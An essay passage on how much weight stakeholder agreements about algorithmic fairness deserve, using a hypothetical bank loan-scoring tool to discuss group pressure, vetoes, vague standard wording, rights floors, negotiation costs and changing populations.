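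But correcting the form would not show that applicants support the tool. To judge how much an agreement means, an outsider would need to know which decisions were still open when discussions began and what changed because people took part. If the bank had already fixed the cut-off and discussed only the wording of its refusal letter, it could honestly say that it had consulted applicants about the letter, but not about the cut-off.

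### Group pressure and ways of speaking

People may agree with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone almost never made a mistake. But each student sat with a group of Asch's assistants, who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the students gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in. When one assistant answered correctly, the students' errors fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) found that people also conformed less when they answered anonymously.

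Suppose eight people discuss a fairness threshold. Three have doubts, but each would speak up only if someone else did first. Nobody does, so the facilitator records a unanimous decision. If she had asked for written answers before the discussion, she would have found three objectors, and each would have learned that they had allies.

Asch's experiments are an imperfect guide to negotiations about fairness because his assistants gave no reasons and the students had nothing at stake. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's (1996) review of 133 similar studies also found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. In a real negotiation, a person who changes their mind may have heard a good argument, so private answers are most useful when collected both before and after the discussion. If someone supports a proposal aloud but still opposes it in private, they were probably not persuaded.

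Some people also find it harder to be heard. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders drew on studies of American juries in which men and people of higher social status tended to talk more and were more likely to lead. She argued that telling people to deliberate will not make others listen to them. Equal speaking time would not fully solve this, because a group can let everyone speak and still believe only the confident speakers. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument about the common good.

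Iris Marion Young made a related criticism in *Communication and the Other* (1996). The norms of debate favour people who speak formally, assertively and unemotionally, which is often a matter of education and class. She wanted discussions to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. In the loan talks, a bank analyst might present a table of error rates, while an applicant describes losing a job because she could not buy a car. The analyst's contribution sounds more objective, but the table doesn't show how a wrongful refusal affects the applicant.

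Stories can mislead too. One moving account from a refused applicant may outweigh the debts of many borrowers who are not there to describe them. The parties can address this by using stories to identify which harms to count, and then counting them. It is harder to help a participant whom the others do not believe. A facilitator can invite her to speak first and ask the bank to check what she describes, but cannot make the others take her account seriously. One of the three teams in *EARN Fairness* reached agreement after a debate that two people dominated, and its final ranking does not show how the other members felt.

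### Vetoes and the status quo

If nothing can change until everyone agrees, a party that benefits from the present arrangement can keep it just by waiting. This is more likely to work in a larger group, because unanimous agreement is less likely. If each party has an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is 73% with three parties, 35% with ten, and 12% with twenty.

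Delaying an agreement also harms people, because wrongful refusals continue by default, without anyone having to agree to them. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a month, half of them from people under 25. At the error rates used earlier, its tool wrongly refuses 300 good payers a month, and a human review of every flag would reduce this to 150. If the bank holds out for six months, it will wrongly refuse 900 more people than it would have with the review.

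The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic defence of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that only a unanimity rule prevents a group from ever imposing burdens on a member without that member's consent, although reaching decisions this way takes a lot of time and effort. Douglas Rae answered in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that a unanimity rule does not protect everyone from unwanted burdens, because people harmed by the existing arrangement never consented to it and a single opponent of change can keep it in place.

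The existing arrangement has an advantage even when nobody has a veto. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical choices and found that they picked an option more often when told it was the status quo. A facilitator could test for this by reversing the question. If loan officers already reviewed every flagged application, would anyone propose stopping the reviews and wrongly refusing another 150 people a month?

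However, abolishing the veto could leave a small group unprotected. A majority might accept a tool that is slightly better for most applicants and much worse for recent migrants. CEN and CENELEC let a majority decide if consensus fails. This prevents deadlock, but the objectors get only a note in the minutes.

The parties could instead keep the veto and change what happens while they disagree, because a veto that protects an unfair arrangement is itself unfair. For example, officers could review every flag until there is a deal. Suspending the tool entirely might be unfair in a different way, since good payers could wait weeks for a loan while the applicants' group held out for better terms.

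### Wording that hides a live dispute

Parties sometimes agree on vague wording because they cannot agree on what to do. In the loan talks, everyone would accept a promise to remove "unjustified" differences between age groups, because each side could interpret it differently. The bank could say that the age groups' default rates justify a gap of 21 percentage points in wrongful refusals, and the applicants' group could disagree.

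The draft European bias standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft by DIN, the German standards body. This leaves a question open, because an applicant might object to more biases than the company that built the tool or the bank that uses it.

According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, providers are to identify the groups at risk under the draft, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set their error tolerances before testing. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every metric at once, but it does not specify which to use.

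Napolitano uses an imaginary hiring tool to show how much this choice can matter. Two groups of 100 people apply. The first group has 50 qualified candidates, and the second, which has faced discrimination, has 20. If the provider wants to recommend an equal share of each group, the tool could recommend 30 people from each. If the provider wants to find 80% of the qualified people in both groups, the tool recommends 40 from the first and 16 from the second. Both choices could fit the draft, although under the first the tool recommends almost twice as many people from the second group.

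So a European consensus on the standard would be an agreement to let each provider decide what is fair and give reasons, rather than a consensus on fairness itself. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but a rejected candidate might want to dispute whether a provider's choice of metric is arbitrary.

It is reasonable to leave the choice of metric open, because one metric is unlikely to suit hiring, lending and welfare, and a committee that insisted on one might never finish. People can also support a modest rule without agreeing on a theory of fairness, as Sunstein argued. Setting tolerances before testing is useful because it stops a provider from picking whichever test its system passes.

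But someone outside the company needs to see the choice. Under the draft, it goes into a "bias profile" for the authorities, though Napolitano points out that applicants have no right to know about it in advance. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare also do not need an external audit before deployment. The people affected may therefore never learn of the dispute that the committee left open.

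The parties to a smaller agreement can test their wording before they sign. A facilitator could show each party three imaginary sets of results and ask privately which results would comply. If the bank accepts a gap of 15 points as "reasonable" and the applicants' group rejects it, they still need to negotiate how large a gap the word allows.

### Rights as a floor under agreements

Some agreements wrong a person even though everyone involved is satisfied. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. In France, according to Napolitano, the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Its owner, Meta, argued that the system simply tries to reach the people most interested. The employers may have been happy with their applicants,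 and the users with their adverts. But a woman who would have applied for a mechanic's job, and was never shown the advert, did not know she had anything to object to.

Rights and anti-discrimination law set minimum protections that the parties to such arrangements cannot waive, though they may agree on anything that meets them. An applicants' group could not validly agree that the bank may charge women more in return for faster decisions, because the right not to face discrimination belongs to each woman and not to her representatives.

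Some stakeholders do not want certain subjects decided by consensus at all. In 2022, ETUC and three other organisations proposed that CEN and CENELEC define areas where standards bodies should not work, including fundamental human rights. ETUC (2024) repeated the proposal and said that, to its knowledge, neither body had taken it up. The proposal would be difficult to apply fully, because somebody has to decide how a company should test a hiring tool for bias. But a standard could specify how to measure a gap between groups and leave legislators or courts to decide how large a gap to allow.

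Curto and Comim's two minimum tests, demographic parity and negative dominance, are more specific. The loan agreement that the parties negotiated with their facilitator fails both. After the human review, the bank would refuse 200 of 1,000 older applicants and 400 of 1,000 younger ones. The agreement fails demographic parity because the refusal rates are unequal, at 20% and 40%, and it fails negative dominance because younger applicants make up two-thirds of the people refused.

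| Policy | Older applicants refused | Younger applicants refused | Good payers refused | Loans to people who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated review | 200 | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Perfect prediction | 200 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect prediction with equal refusal rates | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

Even a tool that predicted every default perfectly would fail, because twice as many younger applicants as older ones would default. To pass, a bank with perfect information could refuse 30% of each group. It would then turn away 100 older people who would repay and lend to 100 younger people who would not. The debt adviser could reasonably say that these loans harm the people they are meant to help.

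A floor does not in itself contradict the idea that stakeholders should decide what is fair. A minimum wage, for example, still leaves unions and employers plenty to negotiate. But demographic parity is one of the interpretations that stakeholders disagree about, so making it compulsory settles a large part of the dispute in advance. Requiring it is also in tension with Curto and Comim's own criticism of such metrics as mechanical.

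None of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* ranked demographic parity first. This is some evidence that ordinary people would not choose it as their main test, but it does not show that they would reject it as a minimum requirement. Someone can care most about equal treatment of similar applicants and still want a limit on how far approval rates diverge. The participants' most common first choice, conditional statistical parity, is a narrower version of demographic parity. In any case, 18 volunteers cannot give up a protection on behalf of everyone else, because people need rights partly to protect them when others may be content to see them treated badly.

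European discrimination law suggests a more flexible minimum standard. A rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Unequal results therefore require justification but do not settle whether the rule is lawful. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, whom Curto and Comim cite for their two tests, likewise argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that statistics should help judges rather than replace their judgement.

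If Curto and Comim's tests worked this way, failing them would require the bank to justify the loan agreement but would not automatically cancel it. The bank would have to show that no method less harsh on younger applicants would avoid as many defaults. The record of the options that the parties considered and rejected might justify the agreement in a way that their signatures alone could not, because it would show what alternatives existed and the disadvantages of each.

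A legal floor can also be disputed. Legislators and judges disagree about rights, and officials can lower the floor, as American regulators did when they dropped disparate impact from their lending rules. Stakeholders can agree to keep a higher standard than the law requires, but their agreement does not bind a rival bank that took no part in it.

### Cost, scale and changing populations

Negotiation is expensive, and some parties can bear the expense more easily than others. If the loan talks cost £60,000, a bank with 100,000 applicants a year would pay 60p per applicant, while a credit union with 500 would pay £120. Volunteers who represent applicants also give up evenings and wages, while the bank's staff attend as part of their jobs. Curto and Comim acknowledge that gathering information and deciding about bias can become an enormous task, which they try to contain by limiting each agreement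 to a specific setting.

Limiting an agreement in this way makes it harder to extend to new settings. As Sloane and colleagues observe, an early consultation loses value as the product spreads beyond the setting where the consultation took place. A company that shows every new customer the agreement from its first project is treating one group's consent as if it were another's.

Organisations can share some of the work of negotiating. A European standard lets thousands of companies rely on one negotiation, and a small lender could start from another lender's draft, reusing its definitions, list of options and evidence about human review. The small lender would still have to ask its own applicants whether they accept the result, though perhaps in a day instead of several months.

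An agreement can also become outdated as conditions change. Suppose a recession raises the share of younger applicants who would default from 40% to 50%. The bank adjusts its tool so that it still catches 75% of the defaulters and 60% of its flags are still correct. Among 1,000 younger applicants, the tool now correctly flags 375 of the 500 who would default and wrongly flags 250 of the 500 who would repay, so the rate of wrong flags among good payers rises from 33.3% to 50%. If loan officers clear half of these wrong flags, 25% of the younger good payers still face refusal, compared with 6.25% of the older ones. The gap between the groups has grown from 10.4 percentage points to almost 19, even though everyone has followed the agreed procedure.

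The people affected by an agreement also change. Seven years after the talks, every adult who was under 25 at the time will be 25 or older, so the agreement will apply to young applicants who had no part in it. Curto and Comim want teams to repeat their process whenever they revise a system, but an unrevised system can also become unfair as the world around it changes. An agreement could therefore reopen automatically if the gap passes a stated limit, and expire after two or three years in any case.

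That would help only if somebody pays for the next round. A company might send out a short survey to meet its duty to review the agreement, and participants who gave up many evenings the first time may not come back. A light review may be enough for a low-stakes system, but the cost of using a system that decides who gets a loan or a benefit includes consulting people again.

### When an agreement deserves weight

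Few real agreements are free of all these problems, and one that falls short may still be better than letting the bank decide alone. An agreement is a stronger reason to think a decision fair when:

- the people who bear its most serious costs took part, or chose and could replace whoever spoke for them
- they joined while the main decision was still open, with independent advice and a tolerable alternative to signing
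- each person could object in private, and the published terms include the objections that remain
- a deadlock would not simply leave the disputed system running
- the parties would give the same verdict on the same test results
- the terms respect rights that nobody in the talks could give away
- someone outside the organisation checks the results, and the agreement reopens when the system or the population changes
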